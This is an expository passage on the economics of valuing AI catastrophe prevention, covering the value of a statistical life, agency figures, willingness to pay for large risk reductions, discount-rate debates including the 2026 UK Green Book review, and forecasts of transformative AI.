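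Analysts sometimes count future people without noticing. One way to value an extinction is to add up the national income that the country would lose in every later year. After the first few decades, most of that income would have gone to people who would now never be born. Valuing only the deaths of people alive at the time leaves them out. Two studies can therefore both claim to count "the cost of a catastrophe" and differ enormously. A study includes future people if its estimated loss keeps growing in years when everyone alive today would have died anyway.

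## Valuing deaths prevented

After deciding whose deaths to count, analysts need a money value for preventing each one. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, such as the reduction from a road barrier or an air filter. An AI catastrophe could put everyone at the same large risk at once, and economists have very little direct evidence of what people would pay to avoid that.

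### Where the figure comes from

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, one of them will die. If each would pay $1,200 to remove the risk, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one death, so the VSL is $12 million. The calculation for one person gives the same answer:

VSL = payment ÷ cut in risk = $1,200 ÷ 0.0001 = $12 million

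The $12 million is a total across the group, not a sum that any one person offered to pay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the figure doesn't estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency once proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" to avoid this confusion, but the old name, "value of a statistical life", is still in use.

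US agencies get the $1,200 mainly from wages. Economists compare workers with similar skills in more and less dangerous jobs and estimate how much extra pay goes with the extra danger. This method is based on real choices involving real money, but it assumes that workers know the risks and could have taken the safer job. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do.

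Shulman and Thornley note that European agencies tend to rely on surveys. Surveys can include retired people and cover risks that no job carries. But the answers are hypothetical, and people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay close to $1,000 to remove a risk ten times as large, but in most surveys people offer much less.

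Published wage studies may also overstate the VSL, because researchers are less likely to publish results that show no extra pay for dangerous work. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles estimated in 2012 that correcting for this bias would cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70–80%. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped bring the method into American government, has found much less bias in studies that use better records of workplace deaths.

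### The official figures

The Department of Transportation (DOT) updated its value of a statistical life in March 2026. According to DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the value is now $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million for each death prevented, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS assumes that this value will rise with real earnings, by about 1.1% a year, so a death prevented in 2035 counts for $15.6 million.

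The EPA recommends valuing each death prevented at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. Inflation alone raises that to about $12 million today. The estimate comes from 26 studies, 21 of them about wages, that the agency used in a 1997 report to Congress.

Britain's Department for Transport values a prevented road death at a little over £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure, based on survey research from the 1990s. Lower incomes explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the choice between using surveys or wage data and from which studies officials picked. An AI programme that only just passed a cost-benefit test in Washington could therefore fail the same test in London, with benefits worth about a fifth of its costs, even if it cut each person's risk by the same amount at the same cost per head.

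### Age and years of life

An agency can put a value on each death prevented or on each year of life saved. In its 2003 Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that the value of a statistical life (VSL) should not vary by age, but suggested that they consider showing results in life-years too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

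HHS derives its value for a year of life from the value of a statistical life (VSL). The people in the underlying studies are about 40 on average, and a 40-year-old American can expect to live 40.7 more years. Discounted at 3% a year, those years come to 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year of life. At 7%, they come to 13.7, and each is worth $1.03 million. At the 3% rate, saving a person with 15 years left would be valued at about $7 million, and saving a child with 70 years left at about $18 million.

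The choice of method matters a great deal for air pollution, which mostly kills old people. It would matter much less for a disaster that killed people of every age, because the typical American is close to 40 and the two methods would give similar totals.

In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that the commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, and went back to a single value for all ages.

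### Foreigners and income

American agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans, although richer people would pay more to be safer. Economists who compare countries usually do adjust for income. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, as HHS assumes it will over time, someone who earns a tenth as much as an American has a VSL about a tenth as high.

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) follows income, preventing a poorer person's death counts for less, which many people would find repugnant. The worldwide benefits of preventing a catastrophe are 24 times the American benefits only if everybody has the same VSL. If the VSL follows income, they are only about four times as large, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. An analyst who counts benefits to foreigners therefore also has to choose which VSL to use for them.

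### What the EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop pricing some of the health benefits of cleaner air, those from reducing fine particles and ozone. In its analysis of a new rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) wrote that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that it would keep counting tons of emissions until it was confident enough to price the effects. The decision drew fierce criticism, though the *New York Times* headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars", quoted by Mondaq, overstated the change.

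Most of the agency's complaints concern steps that come before the VSL, such as how many deaths a ton of pollution causes and whether cuts below the legal limit save lives. The effect on the turbine analysis was still large. The EPA estimated that the rule would save companies between $6 million and $87 million on turbines built up to 2032, counting the fuel saved over each turbine's 30-year life. It estimated that yearly emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, could be anywhere from 296 tons lower to 88 tons higher, but it put no dollar value on either result.

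Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had published ranges as well as single figures for decades, and that scientific panels had repeatedly supported its methods. Hubbell used to lead the EPA group that did this work. They also point out that the EPA gave only a few lines to the uncertainty about costs and kept putting a dollar value on them. Whether benefits also get a dollar value can matter a great deal, since the EPA claimed up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar of cost when it tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024.

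Richard Revesz, an environmental law expert at New York University, argues that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). Viscusi called using a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented" in an email quoted by Newsday. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits, according to ABC News (2026).

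Other agencies still put a dollar value on preventing deaths. DOT and HHS both issued updated figures in March, two months after the EPA's change, and the EPA itself still recommends its own VSL for analyses that do price deaths. The EPA's reasoning is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI. The agency declined to price a danger that epidemiologists have studied for decades. An agency reluctant to price an AI catastrophe, which has never happened, could make the same argument far more plausibly.

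### From small risks to large ones

Multiplying $14.2 million by the roughly 340 million people in the United States gives about $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times what the country produces in a year. Americans could not pay anything close to that to avoid extinction.

The VSL can still be useful for AI, because any policy on offer would at best lower the probability of disaster a little, not turn certain extinction into certain safety. For each person, that is a small cut in risk, much like the one a safer car offers. The size of the cut matters, and the EPA says its own rules typically reduce a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

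The value of a statistical life (VSL) is harder to apply to larger risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a round VSL of $10 million and notes that it implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's output per person.

People would pay less than the multiplication implies, because each dollar they give up hurts more than the last. A simple model shows how much less. Suppose that someone with half as much money values an extra dollar four times as highly, a common assumption in economics. Let W be the money she can draw on, and let X be the VSL multiplied by the cut in her risk. The most she would pay is the sum at which she doesn't mind whether she is safe but poorer, or keeps her money and faces the risk. It works out as

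most she would pay = (X × W) ÷ (X + W)

When X is tiny compared with W, she pays almost exactly X. As X grows, her payment approaches W but never exceeds it. The table applies the formula with a VSL of $14.2 million to two people. The first must pay out of one year's income of $90,000, about US output per head. The second can draw on $2 million over a lifetime.

| Cut in her risk of death | VSL × cut in risk | Most she would pay from one year's income | Most she would pay from lifetime resources |
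|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,400 | $1,420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | $12,300 | $14,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $55,100 | $133,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | $84,600 | $830,000 |
| Certain death to certain safety | $14.2 million | $89,400 | $1.75 million |

For a risk of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the VSL by the risk overstates what a person would pay by about 16% at worst. For a risk of 1 in 100, the result can be roughly right or more than double the true figure, depending on over how long the person can spread the payment. A country is probably closer to the one-year column than a household is, because the researchers and computers needed for safety work have to come from current production or from abroad. For risks of 1 in 10 and above, the VSL is almost useless for estimating what anyone would pay.

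An opposing effect is that someone who expects to die soon has less use for her savings and will spend them more readily. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser called this the "dead-anyway" effect in 1996. It is small when the risk of death is small. For example, a person with a 5% chance of dying would pay about 5% more for each unit of safety than the usual VSL suggests.

### Families, institutions and the economy

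A wage study measures how much extra pay a worker wants for risking her own life while the rest of society carries on. If she dies, her employer replaces her and her relatives bring up her children. In a disaster that killed five billion people, many of those relatives would be dead too, and the hospitals and pension funds that survivors would need might be gone.

Some of this loss involves altruism. People often say they would pay more for a measure that also protects others. The EPA asked its science advisers around 2010 whether to count this, but it has not changed its default figure. Economists have good reason to be careful, because a man who cares about his neighbour's welfare as she sees it cares about the taxes she pays for safety as well as the safety itself. An analyst who adds only his concern for her safety will overstate the benefit. The objection is weaker for parents, who clearly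 value their children's survival at more than the children could pay for it.

The economic loss from a pandemic can be larger than the value of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite an October 2020 estimate by David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, based on a projected 625,000 deaths. At $7 million each, the deaths account for about $4.4 trillion, a little over a quarter of the total. Most of the rest was lost output and lasting illness. If terrorists engineered a similar pandemic with an AI model's help, an analysis that counted only deaths would miss most of the harm.

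Omitting these losses matters most for disasters that leave many people alive, because a complete extinction would leave no survivors to bear them. People's own future earnings and pleasures are already part of what they would pay to stay alive, so adding lost national income to the value of preventing their deaths would count some of that income twice.

The value of preventing a death may also depend on how the person would die. The EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for preventing deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics too. They don't extend this to AI takeover, and it is hard to say whether they should, since nobody knows how people would die in one.

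### Pricing a civilisation

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman tried to deal with disasters on this scale in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. He asked how much consumption society should give up for a small cut in the probability that civilisation as we know it ends. Dividing the sacrifice by the cut in probability gives a value of a statistical civilisation, just as dividing $1,200 by 1 in 10,000 gives a VSL.

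Weitzman needed this number because his calculations had no finite answer without it. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and in the worst climates people would be very poor. He also argued that scientists have too little data to rule such climates out, so their probability falls only slowly as they get worse. Together, these assumptions make the expected value of saving a dollar for the future grow without limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Capping the possible loss makes the total finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which no one has measured.

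William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected that the theorem relies on a loss that becomes infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would pay almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of an asteroid strike, and real societies don't. His objection counts against treating the loss as infinite, but an official who accepts a finite cap still has to choose one.

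One possible cap on the value of preventing extinction is $4.8 quadrillion, the sum of all Americans' values of a statistical life (VSLs). This figure is harmless as long as analysts use it only as a rate for valuing changes in risk. At that rate, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of extinction would be worth about $480 billion, or $1,420 from each American. A higher cap would have to reflect something that individual VSLs leave out, such as the value people place on their country or culture continuing.

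Economists have also directly estimated what societies would give up to avoid large disasters. In 2009, Robert Barro calculated from the history of wars and depressions that people would give up about 20% of GDP every year to avoid such disasters, even without counting deaths. In 2021, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who did count deaths, estimated that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. These figures come from models and depend heavily on how much the modeller assumes people dislike risk.

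Actual behaviour suggests a lower value. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to reduce a COVID-19 death risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk entirely would have been worth $30,000 a person, more than ten times the amount given up. The comparison is rough because the measures removed only part of the risk, most of the people in danger were old, and nobody voted on the 4%.

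In an earlier paper, from 2015, Martin and Pindyck showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should sometimes choose not to avert one, even if averting it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Paying to avert a pandemic leaves people poorer, so giving up another dollar for AI safety or nuclear security is a greater sacrifice. Separate estimates of willingness to pay to avert each threat therefore can't simply be added up.

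### Which risks the VSL can handle

The VSL is a reasonable guide for cuts in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year per person. For cuts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, an analyst should check the total against what people could afford, and above 1 in 100 the VSL is a poor guide. Shulman and Thornley assume, as a low estimate, that their package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cut each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year. Even a package that removed the whole 1% risk they estimate for the decade would cut risk by about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the edge of the first range.

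For the modest cuts in risk that governments could plausibly buy, the method makes the case for AI spending look too weak by leaving out survivors' losses and people's concern for their families. But the official American value of a statistical life may be too high, which would make the case look too strong. If Doucouliagos and his colleagues are right about publication bias, the true value could be a quarter of the official one, close to the British figure.

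The method overstates the case mainly for people who think that AI is very likely to kill them soon and that a policy could remove most of the danger. Even with the error corrected, they would still want to spend a lot. In the one-year column of the table, someone who could remove a 1-in-10 risk of death would give up more than 90% of her income.

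## Choosing the discount rate

American agencies value preventing a death at about $14.2 million. If the death would happen a hundred years from now, that value falls to about $740,000 at a discount rate of 3% and about $16,000 at 7%, and agencies have to report both results. British officials used a headline rate of 3.5% until this autumn and now use 3%. These rates come from different arguments about why a later benefit should count for less, some of which work much better for money than for lives.

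### The Ramsey rule

The British rate comes from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in a 1928 paper how much of its income a nation should save. Suppose a government takes £1 from people this year and gives them £1 plus some interest next year. The social discount rate, r, is the interest rate at which this leaves society no better or worse off.

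People will probably be richer next year, so an extra pound will do less for them. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption per person, and let μ measure how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, someone with twice as much money gets half as much wellbeing from an extra pound. If μ is 2, she gets a quarter as much. A pound next year is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 + g)^μ of a pound this year. Any pure time preference, δ, divides the value again by 1 + δ. The trade breaks even when

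1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^μ

and for small percentages this is very nearly

r = δ + μg

The UK Treasury added a third term, L, for the chance that a catastrophe or some other upheaval would wipe out the benefit before it arrived. With the values it used until this year, the sum was

r = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

More than half of the old rate came from the expectation that people would get richer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the independent review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom that led to the cut, notes that the 2% growth figure was the yearly average for consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. The choice of μ mattered just as much. A μ of 2, as in the model above of what someone would pay to avoid a large risk, would have made the Treasury's rate 5.5%.

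The 1% for catastrophe combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities", according to Freeman and Groom. A 1% chance of extinction every year amounts to a 63% chance over a century, so existential risk can't have been most of the 1% unless the Treasury was far more pessimistic than it ever indicated.

Health had a separate rate of 1.5%, which is the old formula without the growth term. That term is there because richer people get less out of an extra pound, but it isn't obvious that they get less out of an extra year of life. Valuing health in money gives much the same result. If the amount people will pay for safety rises in proportion to their incomes, the value of preventing a death grows at rate g. With μ at 1, that growth cancels the growth term in the discount rate, leaving only pure time preference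 and the allowance for catastrophe.

The US Department of Health and Human Services assumes that its value of a statistical life will rise by about 1.1% a year. This partly offsets discounting, so a 3% discount rate is in effect a 1.9% rate for deaths. If that growth lasted a century, the $740,000 would become about $2.2 million. For a policy that mainly saves lives, the growth forecast therefore matters less than it first appears, and pure time preference matters more.

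Health economists disagree about whether to discount health the way they discount money. Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, argues that because nobody can save or trade health, it makes little sense to ask whether someone would prefer five healthy years now or later.

### The American rates

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took its rates from markets. The 3% in its 2003 circular is roughly what ten-year US government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous 30 years. OMB treats this as the rate at which ordinary savers will give up spending now to spend later. The 3% rate suits rules whose costs reach consumers through higher prices.

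The 7% rate is OMB's estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. If a rule makes a company spend $1 million that it would otherwise have invested at 7%, society loses what the investment would have earned, and the argument is that the rule should return at least as much. This might apply better to a rule that made AI developers spend more on safety than to most rules, because the developers would otherwise have invested some of the money in data centres.

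The 7% rate is a problem because it applies to benefits too, however far away they are. Suppose every dollar a rule costs displaces an investment that would have paid seven cents a year forever. Discounted at 3%, those payments are worth $2.33, so an analyst can count each dollar of cost as $2.33 and then discount everything at 3%. A benefit due in 100 years has to be about 45 times the cost to pass this test. If the analyst simply discounts at 7%, it has to be 868 times the cost. These assumptions favor the 7% rate, since real investments wear out and companies would cover part of the cost by raising prices.

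The Biden administration's 2023 circular replaced both rates with one. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that the rate would follow a moving average of ten-year Treasury rates, which gave 2%. Real interest rates had fallen far since 2003, and OMB's economists thought the old 3% no longer matched what savers could earn. They accounted for displaced investment by adjusting costs, much as in the example above. Since the Trump administration withdrew that circular, agencies have gone back to 3% and 7%. A research grant would probably fare worse than a rule, because the 1992 guidelines for spending programmes use 7% as the main rate.

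The table shows how much of its value a benefit keeps at each rate, if the rate never changes.

| Yearly rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 48% | 23% | 5% |
| 2% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 3% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 3.5% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% nearly triples the weight given to people living a century from now. At 7%, preventing 868 deaths 100 years from now counts the same as preventing one today, which a minister would find hard to defend in public.

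### Why the rate falls for distant years

In 2003 the UK became the first country to build a falling discount rate into its guidance. The rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for the next 45 and 2.5% for the 50 after that.

The main argument for falling rates is that nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose an official thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that she should average the present values at the two rates, not the rates themselves, because she wants the expected present value. A benefit of £100 due in 100 years is worth £37 today at 1% and 76p at 5%. The average is about £19, which is equivalent to a steady rate of 1.7%, compared with 3% if she averaged the rates. The same calculation gives an effective rate of 2.8% over ten years and 1.35% over 200. After a century, the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average, so the result depends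 almost entirely on the 1% case.

Christian Gollier, a French economist, objected in 2004 that the same averaging gives the opposite result when applied to future values. After 100 years, £1 invested today would be worth £2.70 at 1% and £131.50 at 5%. The average is about £67, which implies a rate of 4.3%, and this rate rises with time. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the disagreement together in 2010. Both calculations had ignored how rich people would be in each case. Once the two economists allowed for that, both methods implied that the rate should fall over time, provided that slow growth tends to persist.

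The Treasury based its old schedule of discount rates on historic American interest rates. Freeman and Groom instead used British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the discount rate much. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth lowered it substantially. Many of the people they surveyed expected something like this, with growth slipping from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. They concluded that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and then stay constant. Beyond about 125 years, they think the results depend so heavily on tiny changes in the assumptions that officials should stop using set rates.

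A falling schedule of discount rates can also lead a government to reverse its own plans. Suppose officials plan to build a sea wall 80 years from now that will return 2.6% a year over the following 20 years. Under the rates Freeman and Groom recommend, the plan passes a cost-benefit test today because the rate for those years is 2.25%. When the time comes to build, those 20 years will be in the near future, so the rate for them will be 3% and the plan will fail. The reversal can be sensible if officials have learned more about growth by then, but otherwise it results only from the passage of time.

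### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Most philosophers accept uncertainty and growth as reasons to discount, at least for money. Pure time preference is much more controversial, since it gives a person's happiness or suffering less weight only because of when she lives.

In his 1928 paper, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, though he still worked out what would happen if a society did it. He had been more relaxed three years earlier, when he told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

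The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the fullest case against discounting future harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, he argued, it makes no moral difference whether this happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. He also calculated that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit accepted that predictions become less reliable further into the future, that later people may be richer, and that we can ask only so much sacrifice of the present generation. But he thought analysts should account for each of these directly. A discount rate treats even a harm we are sure of, such as one from buried nuclear waste, as though it became less certain every year.

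Nicholas Stern largely followed this view in his 2006 review of climate change. He set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the risk of human extinction, which this rate puts at about 10% a century. With growth of 1.3% and a μ of 1, his discount rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, whose climate model was the leading rival, used 1.5% for pure time preference, a μ of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. A pound of climate damage in 100 years was worth about 25p today to Stern and less than half a penny to Nordhaus. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

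Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between 1.4% and 5.5%, and μ and growth explain the rest, though much of the coverage presented the dispute as a quarrel about ethics. Nordhaus, unlike Stern, wanted a rate that matched the returns people actually earn, because a government that accepts 1.4% on climate projects when other investments pay 5.5% will leave its descendants poorer than they could have been. He showed that he could match those returns with pure time preference as low as Stern's if he raised μ to 3, and that the model's recommended policy then barely changed.

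Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who shares much of Stern's ethics, used a similar argument about saving. In a simple economy with no technical progress, the best share of income to save is (r − δ) ÷ (μ × r), where r is now the return on investment. With a return of 4% and Stern's other numbers, this gives 97.5%. No society has ever saved that much, and one that did would have almost nothing left to live on. Stern replied that the best share is much lower once the model includes technical progress. Dasgupta concluded that the problem was Stern's low μ rather than his low pure time preference.

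Another of Nordhaus's examples is harder to answer. He supposed a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. He calculated that, by Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 56% of a year's world consumption today to fix it, although the people helped would be much richer than we are. Parfit's reply to this kind of case was that we should limit how much one generation has to sacrifice, not pretend that later people matter less. Many people will find that this better describes what troubles them about the example, but neither Parfit nor the economists had a formula for setting the limit.

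Nordhaus's argument from market returns is weaker for extinction than for climate change. He argues that we can help later people more by investing the money and leaving them richer. Parfit pointed out that this is true only if we actually invest it for them. After an extinction, nobody is left to inherit the investment, so a higher return elsewhere can't make up for the loss.

Economists disagree about the rate of pure time preference. Moritz Drupp and three colleagues, including Freeman and Groom, surveyed about 200 experts on discounting in a study published in 2018. The median answer was 0.5% and the most common was zero. At 0.5%, someone living in 100 years has 61% of the weight of someone alive today. That weight falls to 23% at Nordhaus's 1.5% and rises to 90% at Stern's 0.1%.

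### The 2026 review

During its 2025 review of the Green Book, HM Treasury heard complaints that officials were unclear how to appraise "transformational" schemes. It decided that reviewing the discount rate would help it judge projects with long-term benefits fairly. In December it appointed Freeman and Groom to do this, and they finished in June 2026.

Freeman and Groom first had to decide whether the discount rate should describe how society values later benefits or what private investors can earn. The Green Book's rate was already an estimate of how society values consumption at different times when they wrote *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* (2018) for the Treasury with Michael Spackman. Most of the people they surveyed in 2026 wanted to keep it that way. So did CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, in its *Response to the UK Government review of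 discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom agreed, but they used market returns as a check.

Their version of the formula has a lower growth forecast of 1.5%, a μ of 1.25 and the old 0.5% for pure time preference. In place of the old allowance for catastrophe, they subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

The 2% rate was based on inflation-protected British government bonds, which were paying about 2.2% over 20 or 30 years. The Green Book rate excludes expected inflation, so it isn't directly comparable with ordinary bond yields of around 5%, though commentators sometimes compare the two.

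Freeman and Groom then added 1% because most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is booming, which is when people need it least. More people use a new railway in a boom, for example. The Treasury had long ignored this kind of risk on the theory that a government spreads it over millions of taxpayers. Freeman and Groom reject that theory because a recession hits all the taxpayers at once. Their estimates of the right addition ranged from 0.5% on welfare grounds to 1.9% on market evidence, and they chose 1% as a judgement between the two.

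Other projects pay off most when things go badly. Freeman and Groom call these "social insurance" and give pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks as examples. They would discount these at 1.5%, half a percentage point below the basic 2%. The reasoning is the same as for household insurance, which people buy although they expect to pay in more than they get back, because the money comes when they need it most. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified for the lower rate.

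The recommended schedules make a large difference to distant benefits. The last column shows the present value of £10 billion due in 100 years.

| Schedule | First 30 years | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £10 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard rates | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | £508 million |
| Recommended standard rates | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £778 million |
| Recommended rates for social insurance | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | £3.4 billion |

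A programme to stop AI models helping terrorists to make a pathogen would combine both of Freeman and Groom's examples, and it is hard to see how the Treasury could refuse it the lower rate if it granted that rate to pandemic preparedness. The case is less certain for a programme to stop developers losing control of their systems. Such a disaster has never happened, and it might come during a boom that AI had caused. Still, the disaster would end the boom, and help would then be worth more to the survivors. If no one survived, this argument for a lower rate would fail, because it depends on there being survivors who are poor.

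Freeman and Groom recommend "explicit welfare analysis" instead of a standard discount rate for the largest projects, those that might change the growth of the whole economy. The analyst describes how well off people would be in each possible future, with and without the project, assigns each future a probability, and compares the total wellbeing. This takes far more work and needs many of the same contested assumptions, but they are at least visible. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, which represents British actuaries, similarly asked in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* whether tools designed for incremental decisions suit projects meant to drive fundamental change.

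AI could push the discount rate far up or down. If AI raised consumption growth to 10% a year, as some of its enthusiasts expect, the Ramsey rule with Freeman and Groom's μ would give a discount rate of about 13%, and almost anything more than a few decades away would count for very little. A forecast of disaster would lower the rate. Someone who expects AI to bring either extraordinary wealth or ruin would do better to work through each case separately than to use a rate based on their average. An official who did this for human extinction would also have to decide how much wellbeing to assign to a world with no people, a decision that a standard discount rate allows the official to avoid.

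### What the Treasury decided

Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut to 3% in his Budget statement and announced other changes to the discount rate. On October 28 the Treasury published its response to the review, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and updated the Green Book. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, the University of York reported, leaving three not accepted. They also agreed to review the rate every five years, after it had gone more than two decades without a change.

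Those totals don't show whether the Treasury kept the 1.5% rate for social insurance. Anyone preparing an AI proposal should check the response, one of the documents on HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), and assume 3% unless the Treasury has agreed to a lower rate. In any case, Freeman and Groom wanted the lower rate only for exceptional cases.

The headline rate doesn't reveal what happened to existential risk either, because two different sums lead to it. Freeman and Groom reach 3% by adding a 1% premium for ordinary project risk to their basic 2%, and they leave no separate term for extinction. But the old formula, with nothing changed except the growth forecast, also gives 3%:

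0.5% + (1 × 1.5%) + 1% = 3%

The choice between these approaches matters more for AI than for roads. In the old formula, a greater danger of catastrophe raises the discount rate, because later benefits are less likely to reach anyone. A Treasury that became more worried about extinction would therefore spend less on forests and flood defences. Freeman and Groom's adjustment for disasters lowers the rate, because it covers wars and depressions that leave survivors poor and in need of help. Both effects are real, and a government worried about AI has reason to expect both.

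If extinction is still part of the 1%, an official appraising a policy to prevent it also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. The overlap is probably small. A policy that removed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure Stern used, would make every other benefit due in 100 years worth about 10% more, if it kept working for the whole century.

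## Whether discounting matters if catastrophe could come within decades

Using a discount rate of 2% rather than 7% greatly increases the present value of preventing a death in 2126, but most forecasts of advanced AI are for much earlier dates. This table gives the share of a benefit's value that remains after shorter periods.

| Years until the benefit | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
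| 5 | 91% | 86% | 71% |
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| 20 | 67% | 55% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 41% | 13% |

Moving from 7% to 2% multiplies a benefit by 1.6 if it arrives in ten years and by 4.2 if it arrives in thirty.

Estimates of the risk differ by much more. Toby Ord's figure of 10% for existential risk from AI over the next century, which Shulman and Thornley use, combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe. Most economists are less worried, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Estimates vary widely even for nuclear weapons, which have existed for eighty years. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the yearly chance of a war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5%.

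Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster ten years from now and a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance. Even if the pessimist discounts at 7% and the sceptic at 2%, the pessimist's expected loss is six times as large, and still more than twice as large if the disaster is thirty years away.

The discount rate matters even less when a policy's costs and benefits arrive together. Suppose a government pays for tests on new models every year, and each year's tests protect people in that year. Discounting then reduces each year's costs and benefits by the same proportion, so the ratio of benefits to costs is the same at any rate.

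### When transformative AI may arrive

Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their predicted dates differ by decades, partly because they ask about different milestones.

Some of the earliest forecast dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its AI 2027 scenario. It tracks the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group compared forecasts based on the length of the tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, the most cautious about the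 model's output, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The group's newest forecast is earlier still. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They revised their forecast after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows the work substantially, so an official who expects governments or companies to do so should use later dates.

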